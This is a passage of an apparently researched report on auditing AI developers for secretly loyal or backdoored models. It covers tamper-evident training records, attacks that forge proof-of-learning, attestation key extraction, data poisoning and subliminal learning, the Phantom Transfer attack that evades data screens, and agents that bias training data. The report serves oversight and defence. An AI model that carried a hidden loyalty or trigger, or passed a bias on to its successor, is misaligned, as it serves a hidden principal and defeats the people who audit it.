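A hash can show whether a record has changed. A hash function turns a file of any size into a short value, which is 256 bits long for the common function SHA-256. The same file always gives the same hash, changing one letter gives a different one, and nobody knows a practical way to make two files with the same SHA-256 hash. A company can publish a file's hash today and show the file to an auditor next year. The auditor then hashes the file and compares the result with the published hash. The published hash is a cryptographic commitment, because it fixes the file's contents without revealing them. But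 if the contents are easy to guess, such as a single name, an outsider could hash every likely name and look for a match. The company can prevent this by adding a long random number to the file before hashing it.

If a company hashes a whole dataset at once, an auditor needs the entire dataset to check one document. A Merkle tree avoids this. Suppose a company divides the data for a training run into 1,048,576 files, or shards, of 100 megabytes each, about 105 terabytes in total. It hashes every shard, then joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, which leaves 524,288 values. It repeats the pairing and hashing until, after 20 rounds, one value remains. This value, called the root, is 32 bytes long and commits the company to every shard. The company sends the root to someone outside the company before training begins.

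A year later, an auditor asks for shard 700,000. The company supplies the shard and 20 hashes. The first is the hash of the neighbouring shard, the second covers the neighbouring pair, the third covers the neighbouring group of four, and so on up the tree. The auditor hashes the shard, joins the result to the first of the 20 hashes and hashes them together, then repeats this step with each remaining hash in order. The final hash should match the root, but it will not if anyone has changed a single character of the shard. The 20 hashes total only 640 bytes, and the auditor does not need to see any other shard.

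The auditor must wait until the company has committed to the root, then choose the shard using a random number that the company could not predict. Otherwise the company could prepare clean versions of the shards it expected to show.

### Outside witnesses

Companies constantly add to their records, so they need a way to make later changes detectable in a growing log. In an append-only log, each entry includes the hash of the previous one, so altering an old entry changes every later hash. Company leaders who control the whole log can still hide a change by recalculating those hashes, so someone outside the company has to hold a recent hash to check the log against.

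Web browsers already rely on a system like this. Public logs list the certificates that websites use to prove their identity, and anyone can check that today's log contains all of yesterday's entries, unaltered. Every hour, an AI developer could send the latest root of its training log to a regulator, an audit firm and a university. Each would check that the new log extended the old one, then sign and date the root. The witnesses would also compare roots, so the company couldn't show each of them a different log. An executive who wanted to backdate an approval would have to corrupt all the witnesses or have planned the forgery in advance.

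A witness who receives only what the company sends may receive false records. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues point out that a trainer could produce consistent commitments to computations that never took place. They propose that an auditor tap the cables between a data centre's machines and hash the traffic as it passes. Naci Cankaya of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies risks from advanced AI, makes a similar proposal in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*. The company would keep the readable traffic, and the checker would keep only signed hashes. The checker could later pick moments at random and require the company to produce the matching traffic for examination in a sealed facility. Cankaya designed this for rival states that expect each other to cheat, so it suits a company whose leaders are suspects, but the proposal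 is still a working draft.

### Signed provenance records

A provenance record is a signed, dated entry stating which data, code and people produced a dataset or checkpoint. Software engineers already have formats for such records, including one called in-toto. A project's owner lists the steps for making a program and who may perform each. The person or machine that performs a step signs a statement with the hashes of the files before and after it, so a file altered between two steps won't match the signed hashes.

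Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts (SLSA) is a scale for how far a user can trust such statements. Its first build level requires a record to exist, and the second requires the service that built the software to sign that record. At the third, the service must also keep its signing key away from the people whose software it builds. The Open Source Security Foundation, which maintains SLSA, released the first full version of a model-signing tool in April 2025. The tool hashes all of a model's files and signs the list of hashes.

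A signature on a model shows that the holder of a certain key signed its files, but not how it was trained. To show that, a developer needs a chain of records. The entry for each dataset would name its supplier, the contract and the program that cleaned it. The entry for each training run would give the starting checkpoint, the root of the data, the version of the code, the settings, and the people who requested and approved the run. An auditor could then work backwards from the deployed model to the person who ordered an odd batch of examples.

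Few companies are likely to have a complete chain. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) notes that researchers have found missing or ambiguous records in many widely used datasets. A language model may be able to reconstruct part of the history, but it may also invent details or confirm what the auditor already believes, so the auditor should treat its reconstruction as a list of leads to check.

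### Repeating part of the training

A signed record of which dataset a checkpoint was trained on can be false. An auditor can test the record by repeating some of the training.

In 2021 Hengrui Jia and colleagues proposed proof-of-learning, mainly to settle disputes over who had trained a model. The trainer saves regular checkpoints and a list of the data used between them, and a checker reruns the training between some of the checkpoints. *Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?* (2023) states the test formally. The checker applies the training rule g to one recorded set of weights, θᵢ, and the data the trainer claims to have used next, xᵢ. The result, g(θᵢ, xᵢ), must be within a small distance ε of the next recorded weights, θᵢ₊₁.

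The tolerance ε allows for harmless numerical differences between machines, but a trainer may also be able to use it to replace the real data with other data that changes the weights in almost the same way. An executive could then claim that a loyal model was trained on innocuous documents. Researchers have also found ways to fabricate an entire training history. A forger can start from supposedly random weights that are already close to the finished model, or arrange the examples so that they push the weights in a chosen direction. A forger can also join the beginning of an honest run to the end of a secret one, and may add invented checkpoints in between to hide the jump.

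*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) aims to defeat these attacks with proof of training data, a procedure that convinces a checker which data produced a set of weights. The trainer hashes every example, combines the hashes with a short random number and hashes the result to get a seed. The seed determines both the starting weights and the order of the examples. Changing one example changes the seed, and with it the starting weights and the order, so a forger cannot design examples to suit weights that the model will reach only later.

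They also found that a checkpoint predicts examples from the training segment just before it unusually well, and that this effect fades as training continues. Invented checkpoints lack this pattern. The team tested this on a GPT-2 model with 124 million weights and on published models with up to 1 billion weights. Checking 1 per cent of the data took about 1.3 per cent as much computing as the original training.

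The method works less well for the changes an investigator of secret loyalties would worry about most. Choi and colleagues secretly added data to a single segment of a run, either 50 per cent more from the same source or 5 per cent more from a different one. The memory test missed the addition, because a checker cannot test for examples it has never seen. The weights did move suspiciously far in that segment, and repeating the segment exposed the addition. But Choi and colleagues acknowledge that their methods would miss a modest amount of data added to a few segments, and cannot yet detect hidden behaviours inserted that way. Their method also does not cover reinforcement learning, in which the model generates much of its own training data. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) lists these gaps among unsolved problems, along with the need to show the checker confidential data,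 weights and code.

A newer system, described in *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026), handles added data better. The software records every update to the weights as it happens. Each signed entry contains hashes of the data and a compressed fingerprint of the weights before and after the update, and the software repeats a random 1 per cent of updates to check them. In Liu and Sharma's experiments, it almost always caught added, removed or swapped data in the amounts that earlier research had found sufficient to corrupt a model. It also caught a model that Liu and Sharma had altered with full knowledge of the fingerprint.

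A disguised program on the trainer's own machines produces the signatures, and Liu and Sharma assume that the trainer cannot forge, extract or modify it. They designed the system mainly to make research results credible. A frontier developer's engineers, acting on a chief executive's orders with complete control of the machines, would be a much harder test of that assumption.

### Why honest runs give different numbers

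Repeating a training segment is harder because computers don't always give the same answer. Graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that do most AI training, round their results, so the order of addition matters. In a common 16-bit format, adding 65,504 and −65,504 and then adding 1 gives 1. Adding −65,504 and 1 first gives −65,504, because the format can't represent −65,503, and adding 65,504 then gives 0. *Hawkeye* (Badash, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) gives a short multiplication for which one Nvidia chip returns 0 and another returns 0.0020. Over a long run, such differences can produce noticeably different weights.

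An auditor who finds a mismatch has to decide whether rounding or tampering caused it, and a company under suspicion will naturally blame rounding. Badash and colleagues worked out how three generations of Nvidia chips round and add, and reproduced the chips' matrix multiplications exactly on ordinary processors in every test. Matrix multiplication is most of the work in training, but not all of it. The auditor also has to know which chip the company used to apply this method.

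The company can also make its training repeatable from the start. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues measured a slowdown of 1.6 to 8.2 per cent when they made training exactly repeatable on the same kind of hardware for a model with 7 billion weights. Getting identical results on different kinds of chip adds more overhead. *Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) reports about 60 per cent for a model with 1 billion weights.

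Exact repetition makes disputes much easier to settle. In Arun and colleagues' system, when two parties run the same training and get different results, they compare hashes of their checkpoints to find the first interval where the hashes differ. They repeat that interval, saving checkpoints more often, until they have isolated a single step and then a single operation within it. A referee needs to repeat only that operation to show which party is wrong. In an audit, an independent laboratory could be the second party. It would have to repeat the whole run, which is realistic for a short piece of post-training but not for pre-training a frontier model.

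### Proving training without revealing it

A zero-knowledge proof lets a company convince an auditor that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it. To prove a training step, the company commits to the data and the weights, expresses the step as a very large set of equations, and proves that it knows intermediate values that satisfy all of them. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) explains one common technique, which reduces a claim about a sum of 2ⁿ terms to n short rounds. In each round the auditor sends a random number, and a company that has lied will almost certainly give an inconsistent answer. Checking the proof takes seconds at most, but producing it is very slow.

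Most systems for large models therefore prove only part of the process. *VeriLoRA* (2025) covers a form of fine-tuning that saves compute by training a small add-on and leaving the original weights unchanged. Xia and colleagues report that, for a model with 13 billion weights, proving each step takes about four minutes on one GPU, roughly a thousand times as long as the step itself. A run of 1,000 steps would therefore take almost three days to prove. An investigation could wait that long, but frontier models are much larger.

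In *zkLLMPoT*, Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026) test the finished model instead of proving how it was trained. The company commits to a finished checkpoint, the auditor then chooses test text, and the company proves how well the committed model predicts it. This stops the company from substituting a cleaner model once it has seen the test. An auditor with a suspicious document could use this method to check whether the model predicts that document unusually well, which would suggest that the document was in the training data. The researchers estimated the computing requirements by adding up measurements of separate operations rather than timing one complete proof.

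The table gives the main recent results. The number of weights is the largest for which each source reports a cost.

| System | What it checks | Weights | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and Sharma | Every recorded update, with 1% repeated | 2.02 billion | Up to 19% more time and 11% more memory |
| Arun and colleagues | Where two runs first differ | About 1 billion | About 60% overhead, plus the second run |
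| *VeriLoRA* | Each step of add-on fine-tuning | 13 billion | 249 seconds a step |
| *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* | Fine-tuning steps and the origin of their data | Not reported | 17–31 seconds a step |
| Liang and colleagues | A finished checkpoint's score on chosen text | 13 billion | 131 seconds for 512 tokens (words or parts of words) |
| Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues | Randomly chosen steps of pre-training | 405 billion (estimate only) | 2–10% of the cost of training |

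Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues think a working prototype of their design could be ready around mid-2029. It would combine committed records with network taps and prove only the steps an auditor picked. Their first version would not cover reinforcement learning or models that activate only some of their weights for each word, so it would leave out much of what frontier developers now do.

Trade secrets are another obstacle. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) notes that these proofs normally hide the data and weights but reveal the training procedure, which companies guard closely. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues' design would keep the procedure private too.

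A valid proof also doesn't show whether the training was proper. If the committed dataset contains 200 examples that teach loyalty to the chief executive, the company can still truthfully prove that it trained on that dataset. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes a system called ZkAudit that partly solves this problem. The company commits to the data and weights and proves that training on the data produced the weights, and auditors can later ask for the result of any calculation on them. An auditor could ask how many examples mention the chief executive without seeing the data itself. But Liang and colleagues list the largest ZkAudit model at only 3.5 million weights, and somebody would still have to read the examples to judge whether they were proper.

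### Attestation by hardware

Attestation is much faster. A processor with this feature hashes the software it has loaded and signs the result with a key that the manufacturer built in. An auditor who trusts the manufacturer can then confirm that a machine is running a particular program and set of weights. Jianwei Zhu and colleagues (2024) found that the protected mode of Nvidia's H100 chips slowed most typical language model requests by less than 7 per cent, with models of up to 70 billion weights.

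Cankaya rejects attestation as the sole safeguard between rival states because neither would trust the other's chip suppliers. This is less of a problem when the suspect is a chief executive, because chief executives do not normally control Nvidia or Intel. An executive's physical access to the servers is a greater worry. In October 2025, researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University showed that equipment costing less than $1,000, attached to a server's memory, could extract the secret keys that Intel and AMD processors use for attestation. Unlike an outsider, who would have to break into the data centre, an executive could send a technician to attach it. Attestation is therefore stronger evidence when a cloud provider runs the machines or an outside custodian controls who can touch them.

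### False records and missing records

These methods show that a record has not changed since a certain date, or that a computation matches it, but not that the record was true when written. An entry may list a data supplier as the source of a batch of examples that the chief executive's assistant wrote. Its hash will be correct, and so will its signature if the chief executive's staff hold the signing key. Splitting the key between people in different reporting lines, one of them outside the company, makes it harder to get a false entry signed, but they can still sign one that they believe is true.

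The auditor has to trace some records back to their origins, for example by asking the supplier for its own copy. Suppose 100 of a company's million records give false origins. If the auditor traces 10,000 records at random, each false record has a 99 per cent chance of being missed. The chance of missing all 100 is about 0.99 to the power of 100, or 37 per cent, so the auditor has a 63 per cent chance of finding at least one. To raise that chance to 95 per cent, the auditor would have to trace about 30,000 records.

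Other evidence can greatly reduce the work. If access logs show that people uploaded only 20,000 of the records by hand, and the false ones are among those, tracing 600 of them gives the same 95 per cent chance. With only 10 false records among the full million, the auditor would need to trace about 259,000. These figures assume that the auditor can recognise a false origin and that the supplier tells the truth. The auditor may learn more from the records' contents than from their stated origins.

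An executive can also leave a training run out of the records. If the run changed the deployed model, the chain should have a gap, because either the deployed weights will not match the last recorded checkpoint or an auditor who repeats the last recorded step will get a different result. But a run can matter without directly changing the deployed model. Engineers might have trained a separate loyal model to write training examples for the main one, or a loyal model that only the company's own staff use.

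Compute accounting is the main check for runs of this kind. The auditor estimates how much computing the company's chips did and verifies as many of the declared uses as possible. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) describes several ways to estimate the total with sensors outside the chips. In the simplest, the auditor counts the hours the chips were active and assumes that the declared work ran efficiently. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes that future chips issue a signed receipt for each job, so a company could show that its receipts add up to its full capacity.

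Such accounting can expose a large hidden run much more easily than a small one. A company with 10,000 chips has 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. If the auditor verifies 97 per cent of them, 216,000 remain unexplained. An engineer who used 64 chips for one day to train a loyalty into a model would need only 1,536 chip-hours, about 0.02 per cent of the total. Chips also often repeat calculations during training to save memory, so they do more work than the declared job requires. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) notes that a cheat could claim that secret work was this repetition.

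Research on verifying treaties concentrates on frontier-scale training. *Verifiable constraints on frontier training via proofs of compartmentalization* proposes tests that large training runs would fail and ordinary use of a model would pass. A short fine-tuning run might also pass, so an auditor looking for secret loyalties should compare records job by job instead of relying on total compute. Every job in the scheduler's log should have an entry in the provenance records, and each machine that drew power should have had a job. The auditor should also ask finance staff about payments to cloud providers that the company has not declared, because these checks cover only the machines the auditor knows about.

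### Are the audited weights the deployed ones?

Even perfect records of a checkpoint are of little use to customers if the company runs a different one. The auditor can check this directly by hashing the weights on the machines that serve customers and comparing the result with the hash of the audited copy. The two hashes will often differ for innocent reasons, because companies usually compress weights for deployment and divide them among several chips. The company should therefore record how it converted the checkpoint. The auditor can then repeat the conversion on the audited copy and hash the result, which should match the hash of the deployed weights exactly.

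The cloud provider, or a processor with attestation, should hash the file in use on the live machines at times the company can't predict. If the company did this itself, an employee who reports to a suspect could easily hash the approved file in storage instead.

Comparing answers is a weaker test. The auditor can send the same questions to the public service and to the audited copy, and check whether both assign the same probabilities to each possible next word. This can reveal that a company has swapped in a cheaper model. But a version with a narrow secret loyalty might answer almost every question as the audited model does, and any small differences could look like rounding errors.

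Zero-knowledge proofs could eventually tie each answer to the committed weights, and they are improving quickly. One system that Xia and colleagues surveyed takes almost 15 minutes to prove that a model with 13 billion weights processed a text of 2,048 tokens. A newer commercial system, Attestable, handles a model with 31 billion weights at 53 tokens a second on a single H100, according to its maker. A customer who received such a proof would know that the answer came from the committed model, but not whether that model was loyal to somebody.

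Cankaya's network taps would not require a proof for every answer. A tap would record a hash of each request and reply as customers used the service. Weeks later, the auditor would choose some of these exchanges at random, and the company would have to supply the originals and reproduce the replies with the approved weights in a sealed facility. The company could not treat the audited requests differently, because nobody would know in advance which ones the auditor would choose.

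## Examining the training data and its origins

Once the auditor has a tamper-evident copy of the post-training data, someone has to work out what the data would teach a model. Reading all of it is impractical, because one person working full-time would need about eight years to read a million examples at one minute each.

### Getting the full inventory

The auditor should build the inventory from the files the training jobs read, and only then compare it with the data team's list. The auditor should look early at any file that appears in the job logs but not on that list.

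The inventory should cover worked examples, preference pairs (two answers to the same question, one marked as better), and the questions and scoring rules used in reinforcement learning. It should also include the instructions given to human writers and raters, because ratings that look neutral may follow a biased rule.

Discarded data also belongs in the inventory, because an insider who tried several drafts before finding one that passed the filters may have left the failures among the rejects. Banerjee and Aarne recommend that companies log every filter and change they apply to a dataset, and warn that an attacker may swap a filter for a weaker one. Such a log lets an auditor see whether somebody exempted one batch from the usual checks.

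### Screening with a language model

A language model can read every training example and rate how worrying it looks. The auditor should use another developer's model for this, not the suspect one.

Lamerton and Roger tested such a screen in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*. They had used poisoned conversations to make models loyal to a particular politician, and they mixed these with ordinary chatbot conversations at three concentrations. They drew 100 random conversations from each mix and had Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, rate each one as training data from 1 (completely fine) to 5 (very concerning). The instructions did not mention loyalty or politics.

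| Poisoned share of the mix | Poisoned conversations expected in 100 | Rated 5 | Of those, poisoned | Range consistent with the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | 12 or 13 | 7 | 5 (71%) | 36–92% |
| 6.25% | 6 | 5 | 3 (60%) | 23–88% |
| 3.125% | 3 | 3 | 1 (33%) | 6–79% |

These counts are so small that the 95 per cent confidence intervals calculated from them, shown in the last column, overlap heavily. The test therefore can't establish that the screen gets worse as poison becomes rarer, although it very probably does. Lamerton and Roger conclude that dataset monitoring identifies poisoned samples "reliably", but 15 flagged conversations are weak evidence for that. They do not report how many poisoned conversations the screen missed. If the first sample contained the expected dozen or so, more than half of them got a rating below 5.

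The poisoned conversations were also fairly blatant, since many encouraged users towards political violence. But a conversation in which the model recommends the chief executive's other company over an equally good supplier would look ordinary. Lamerton and Roger acknowledge that subtler data might evade monitoring entirely.

An auditor can measure a screen's hit rate by planting known examples. Banerjee and Aarne suggest that companies do this to check that nobody has tampered with their filters. The auditor could write 100 examples of loyal behaviour, some obvious and some subtle, hide them in a copy of the data and count how many the screen flags. The measured rate will be too high if the suspect was better at hiding examples than the auditor.

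### Why most flags will be false

The poisoned share may be far below 3 per cent. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) describes 72 models trained from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion weights. The researchers added 100, 250 or 500 documents meant to teach the model to produce gibberish after a certain phrase. At every model size, 250 documents were enough and 100 were not, even though the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the largest models, 250 documents made up 0.00016 per cent of the training text.

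Souly and colleagues found a similar result with fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller dataset. They trained a model to comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger phrase, and increasing the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference.

Producing gibberish on cue is one of the simplest hidden behaviours, though. Souly and colleagues did not test whether this behaviour would survive realistic post-training, and further clean training weakened another simple trigger they had planted. Behaviour that requires judgement seems to need much more data. Lamerton and Roger taught a model to answer a fixed phrase with a declaration of love for the politician with fewer than 900 examples, but their narrow secret loyalty needed the full set of about 60,000. For an auditor looking for a secret loyalty, 250 examples is therefore closer to a worst case than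 to a likely number.

Suppose that 250 examples in a million are poisoned, and that a screen flags 90 per cent of those and 1 per cent of the clean ones. It will flag 225 poisoned examples and about 9,998 clean ones, so about 2 per cent of the flags will be correct. Reading all 10,223 at two minutes each would take about 340 hours, or roughly two weeks for four people. That is tedious but feasible, if the readers can recognise a poisoned example.

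Comparing versions of the dataset can greatly improve these odds. Suppose the dataset grew by 3,000 examples in the week of the suspected change, and all 250 poisoned ones were among them. The same screen would flag 225 poisoned examples and about 28 clean ones, so 89 per cent of the flags would be correct. The auditor could also skip the screen and read all 3,000. The comparison should include deletions and edits, because somebody could also bias a model by removing examples that criticise the chief executive.

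### Searching for the people the model might serve

The auditor can also search the data for each suspected principal. The search terms should include nicknames, companies, investments, rivals and favourite causes, in every language the model handles. A chief executive will naturally turn up often in the company's own data, so the number of mentions means little by itself. The auditor can learn more by comparing how the examples treat the chief executive and the heads of rival companies in response to the same question, such as one about a failed product.

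A search of this kind depends on having the right name on the list. *Localize-and-Detect* (2026) describes a related problem. Its method compares a fine-tuned model's answers with the original model's across a list of candidate tasks, to find the one on which somebody has biased the model. When the researchers left the true task off the list, the method failed to identify most of the poisoned models correctly. It also sometimes mistook words from legitimate fine-tuning for bias, because it had no information about which tasks the developer had trained the model on. Records of the training data would help prevent this second kind of error.

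Bias in preference pairs may be visible only across thousands of choices. The rater may have picked the answer kinder to the chief executive whenever two answers were about equally good, and no single choice would look wrong. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to find such patterns before training. The method breaks a model's internal activity into features that roughly correspond to concepts, then tests which concepts appear significantly more often in the preferred answers than in the rejected ones. It revealed that training on Dolci, a widely used public preference dataset, made a model easier to talk out of its safeguards.

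An auditor could use the same test to check whether the winning answers praise a suspect more often than the losing ones. But Bhalla and colleagues did not look for loyalty to a person, and a few hundred biased pairs in a million might not produce a statistically significant difference.

### When harmless text carries a preference

All these searches depend on something in the poisoned text giving it away. In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues showed, in experiments on what they called subliminal learning, that the text may contain no such sign.

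*Mechanist* (2026) describes the standard procedure. Researchers give a "teacher" model a trait, such as a love of owls, and have it write unrelated text, such as sequences of numbers. They discard anything that is badly formatted or might be connected with the trait. They then take another copy of the original model, the "student", and fine-tune it on the remaining text. When they ask the student about animals, it also favours owls.

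Cloud and colleagues also proved that, when teacher and student share the same starting weights, a single small enough training step on anything the teacher writes moves the student's weights towards the teacher's. *Defence Against the Dark Arts of Distillation* (Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a company using a politically biased model to generate code or mathematical reasoning for training. The next model might pick up the bias, and no filter would detect political content in the code.

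The effect is fragile. It usually requires the teacher and student to come from the same original model, and it can disappear when the student is run with a different system prompt from the one used in training. Some models hardly show it under the standard procedure.

Banerjee and Aarne wrote that they knew of no technique for detecting subliminal learning. Researchers have since published at least two that work for simple preferences.

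*Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (Hu, Koyejo and Potts, 2026) presents a method that searches for the hidden instruction that best explains the data. If a model wrote a text under a certain system prompt, in theory no other prompt makes that text as probable. From number sequences alone, the method recovered a prompt that named the right animal in 18 of 20 runs. It succeeded even with data that had failed to influence a student. When the researchers diluted the data with unrelated numbers, the method stopped working at about the point where the data stopped affecting the student. It was much less reliable when they had biased the teacher by altering its internal activity instead of instructing it.

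Egan and colleagues look for the trait without having to guess what it is. They fine-tune copies of one model on several datasets from the same teacher and record how each dataset changes the weights. Different tasks require different changes, but the teacher's trait should push the weights in nearly the same direction every time. If Δ̄ is the average change and S measures how much the changes vary between datasets, their estimate of the trait's direction is S⁻¹Δ̄, scaled to length one. Multiplying by S⁻¹ plays down the directions in which the changes vary most. When they amplified the estimated direction in a model, the model began to mention the teacher's favourite animal in unrelated conversations.

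This calculation always produces a direction, even when there is no hidden trait, so an auditor would have to check whether exaggerating that direction changes the model's opinions or only its competence. Both methods have so far succeeded mainly with animal preferences in small models. Egan and colleagues' method also requires the auditor to know which datasets came from the same teacher, which the auditor has to learn from the company's records.

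### Phantom Transfer

A later attack removes one of the main limits of subliminal learning, the need for the teacher and student models to be related. In *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026), a model instructed to favour a target (Catholicism, Ronald Reagan, Stalin or the United Kingdom) wrote short answers to ordinary questions. Filters removed any answer that seemed to refer to the target, and the remaining ones look banal. One describes an API, a standard connection between programs, as "A software intermediary." Models from several unrelated families still came to favour the target after training on these answers.

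Draganov and colleagues then tried 11 defences that inspect or alter the data. In one, they told a language model exactly how the attack worked and what its target was, and it still flagged at most 5.8 per cent of the poisoned examples. In another, a model paraphrased every answer. After training on the paraphrases, GPT-4.1 named Reagan as its favourite in 60 per cent of tests, compared with 80 per cent when the only defence was to delete a random tenth of the data. After training on clean data, the figure was near zero. The informed language model caught every poisoned example in several older kinds of attack, so the defences were not simply bad.

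Draganov and colleagues had partial success with one defence, a classifier trained on real poisoned examples for all four targets. It eliminated the preference for Stalin in GPT-4.1 Mini but not the other three preferences. An auditor would not normally have real poisoned examples to train on.

The attack has limits that matter when investigating executives. Most of the datasets contained only poisoned answers, and success depended on the percentage that were poisoned, so 2,000 poisoned answers among 5,000 worked as well as 4,000 among 10,000. Souly and colleagues had found that the absolute number mattered most. The results probably differ because clean text rarely contains a secret trigger phrase, so training on it does little to weaken the model's response to that phrase, whereas training on ordinary answers weakens a general attitude. An attacker would therefore probably have to control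 much of a fine-tuning dataset, and a batch that large is easier to notice in the records.

The models also learned to express fondness, which is far from scheming on a principal's behalf. Draganov and colleagues tested only short answers, did not include reinforcement learning, and did not formally test whether human readers would notice anything odd.

Tests of the finished models gave mixed results. When Draganov and colleagues asked a poisoned model direct questions about its preferences, a second model flagged a problem in every evaluation, compared with 30 per cent of evaluations of a clean model. An automated auditing agent could barely tell the two apart. Direct questioning worked much less well on a version whose preference for Catholicism appeared mainly when the user mentioned Reagan. An auditor may therefore find an attitude by questioning a model even when nobody can see it in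 the data, but this is harder if the attitude appears mainly under narrow conditions.

If the company kept the teacher's instructions, auditors can read the preference there in plain words and don't have to detect it in the answers. Draganov and colleagues recommend combining records of where data came from with checks on both the dataset and the trained model. Those records may be the easiest place to find the influence if an auditor has the authority to demand them.

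### Following one batch back to its maker

Suppose an auditor picks out a batch of 12,000 short answers to questions about accounting software. None of the answers mentions the chief executive. The batch stands out only because somebody added it three days before the final training run, without the usual review.

The auditor uses the batch's hash to find its upload record, which identifies the computing job that produced the answers. The job's settings show which model generated them. The auditor then hashes that model's weights and compares the result with the list of approved checkpoints. If the model is an unlisted fine-tuned version, the auditor has a second model to investigate, along with its training data. Banerjee and Aarne want companies to record which model generated each synthetic example and to be especially careful with output from the model being trained, because subliminal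 learning works best when the model generating the data is related to the model learning from it.

The auditor then reads the instructions that the generating model received, including any text the job inserted while running. The rule for choosing which answers to keep matters just as much. A job could use a neutral prompt, generate ten answers to each question and keep the one most favourable to the chief executive's investments. Selecting from existing data can also affect a model. Hu and colleagues, following a method from earlier research, trained five models on preference pairs they had selected from a public dataset for agreement with a hidden instruction. All five became more sycophantic, although pairs chosen this way appear unrelated to the instruction.

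The recorded instructions may be false, and Hu and colleagues' work suggests a way to check them. The auditor can calculate how well the model that generated the batch predicts it under the recorded prompt and under alternatives. In Hu and colleagues' experiments, the average prediction error was 0.410 with the true prompt and 0.516 with the model's default prompt. If another prompt fits the batch clearly better than the recorded one, the record is probably wrong or incomplete. Nobody appears to have tried this in a real audit. Filtering the answers would also affect the prediction errors.

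Suppose the prompt tells the model to write as an adviser who admires a certain group of companies, and the chief executive owns shares in all of them. The code repository shows which account added that line and when. The job owner may be someone else who ran a script at a colleague's request. The approval may describe the batch as "better tone on finance questions", and the approver may never have opened the file. The auditor therefore needs to know who asked for the batch, who wrote the prompt, who ran the job and what the approver saw.

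There could be an innocent explanation. A marketing team might have written the prompt for a product demonstration, and an engineer short of finance examples might have reused the output. The auditor can get names, dates and the exact wording from the records, but may not be able to tell from them whether anybody meant the model to be loyal.

OpenAI has publicly described how it traced a much less serious trait, its models' habit of mentioning goblins and gremlins at odd moments. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* reports that mentions of goblins rose by 175 per cent after OpenAI launched GPT-5.1. An optional "Nerdy" personality produced only 2.5 per cent of responses but 66.7 per cent of goblin mentions. OpenAI found that a reward signal for that personality gave higher scores to answers containing such creatures. The habit then spread beyond the personality. Gizmodo's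 *The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us* quotes OpenAI's explanation that such spread is especially likely when a company reuses a model's outputs as training data.

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* reports that the company removed the reward that had encouraged its models to mention goblins and filtered such creatures out of its training data, but GPT-5.5 had already started training and had the same habit. The trait reached the next model before the fix even though OpenAI had its own records and no reason to hide the cause, and even though the trait was much more conspicuous than a secret loyalty would be.

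### When the records are missing

Records go missing for ordinary reasons. Engineers run quick experiments outside the official system, delete intermediate files to save space, or leave the company. An auditor who finds a gap should compare it with the records for similar batches. If nearly every batch from that quarter has a complete history, and the six exceptions all came from one small team in the same week, the gap is suspicious. The gap means much less if half the batches lack a history.

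The logs of the machines that generated the answers, or an outside provider's bill, may preserve some of the history. The auditor can also use Hu and colleagues' method to try to recover the prompt from the answers, and treat the result as a lead.

The auditor can also test what the batch does by taking the checkpoint from just before the batch entered training and fine-tuning two copies, one with the batch and one without it. If only the copy with the batch starts to favour the suspect's companies, and repeated runs give the same result, the batch contributes to the favouritism, however harmless it looks. This test costs far less than training a frontier model, but it could miss a loyalty with an unknown activation condition, or one that appears only when several batches are combined.

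The research organisation Forethought expects that audits of finished models will ultimately be insufficient unless companies also keep tamper-proof records of all their training data. It makes this judgement in *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026), which it calls a rough research note, and the experiments on Phantom Transfer give the judgement some support. Forethought also suggests special care with data generated midway through training, because a person with access to the half-trained model could tailor innocuous-looking text to it. A company could check the origin of such data before using it.

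### Data made by AI agents

An engineer can now ask an AI agent to improve a model's answers on some subject. The agent may write the prompts, run the generating model, filter the results and start the training job, and a second agent may approve it. The records then list an agent's account as the job's owner, so the auditor has to trace the requests back through the agents to a person.

Instructions can change as agents pass them on. Suppose an executive asks an agent to make sure the model is fair to the company's leadership. That agent asks another to reduce unfair criticism of the leadership, and the second agent discards every critical example. The resulting model may favour the executive although nobody explicitly asked for that. The auditor would need the wording of the original request and evidence of whether the executive saw the results and was content with them.

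Orders to AI agents may be easier to investigate than orders to employees, because an executive can instruct an employee out loud but usually has to type an order to an agent, and the company's systems may keep the text. The auditor should check whether anyone turned off this logging or gave the agent a separate account.

The hardest case is a secretly loyal model that generates training data for its successor. Banerjee and Aarne warn that secret loyalties could spread this way. No executive would have to give a new order, so whoever approved the latest batch might have done so honestly, and the original instruction might date from several models earlier. The auditor would have to trace the chain of generating models back to one that came from outside the company or predates the suspects' access to training.

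## Testing the model for a secret loyalty

Training data may be missing or look harmless, so the auditor should also test the model itself. The auditor can question it, write the openings of its answers and let it continue, have another AI probe it in long conversations, compare how it treats different people, and examine its internal activity. Before testing, the auditor should confirm that the copy being tested has the same weights as the deployed model.

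### Questions and prefilled answers

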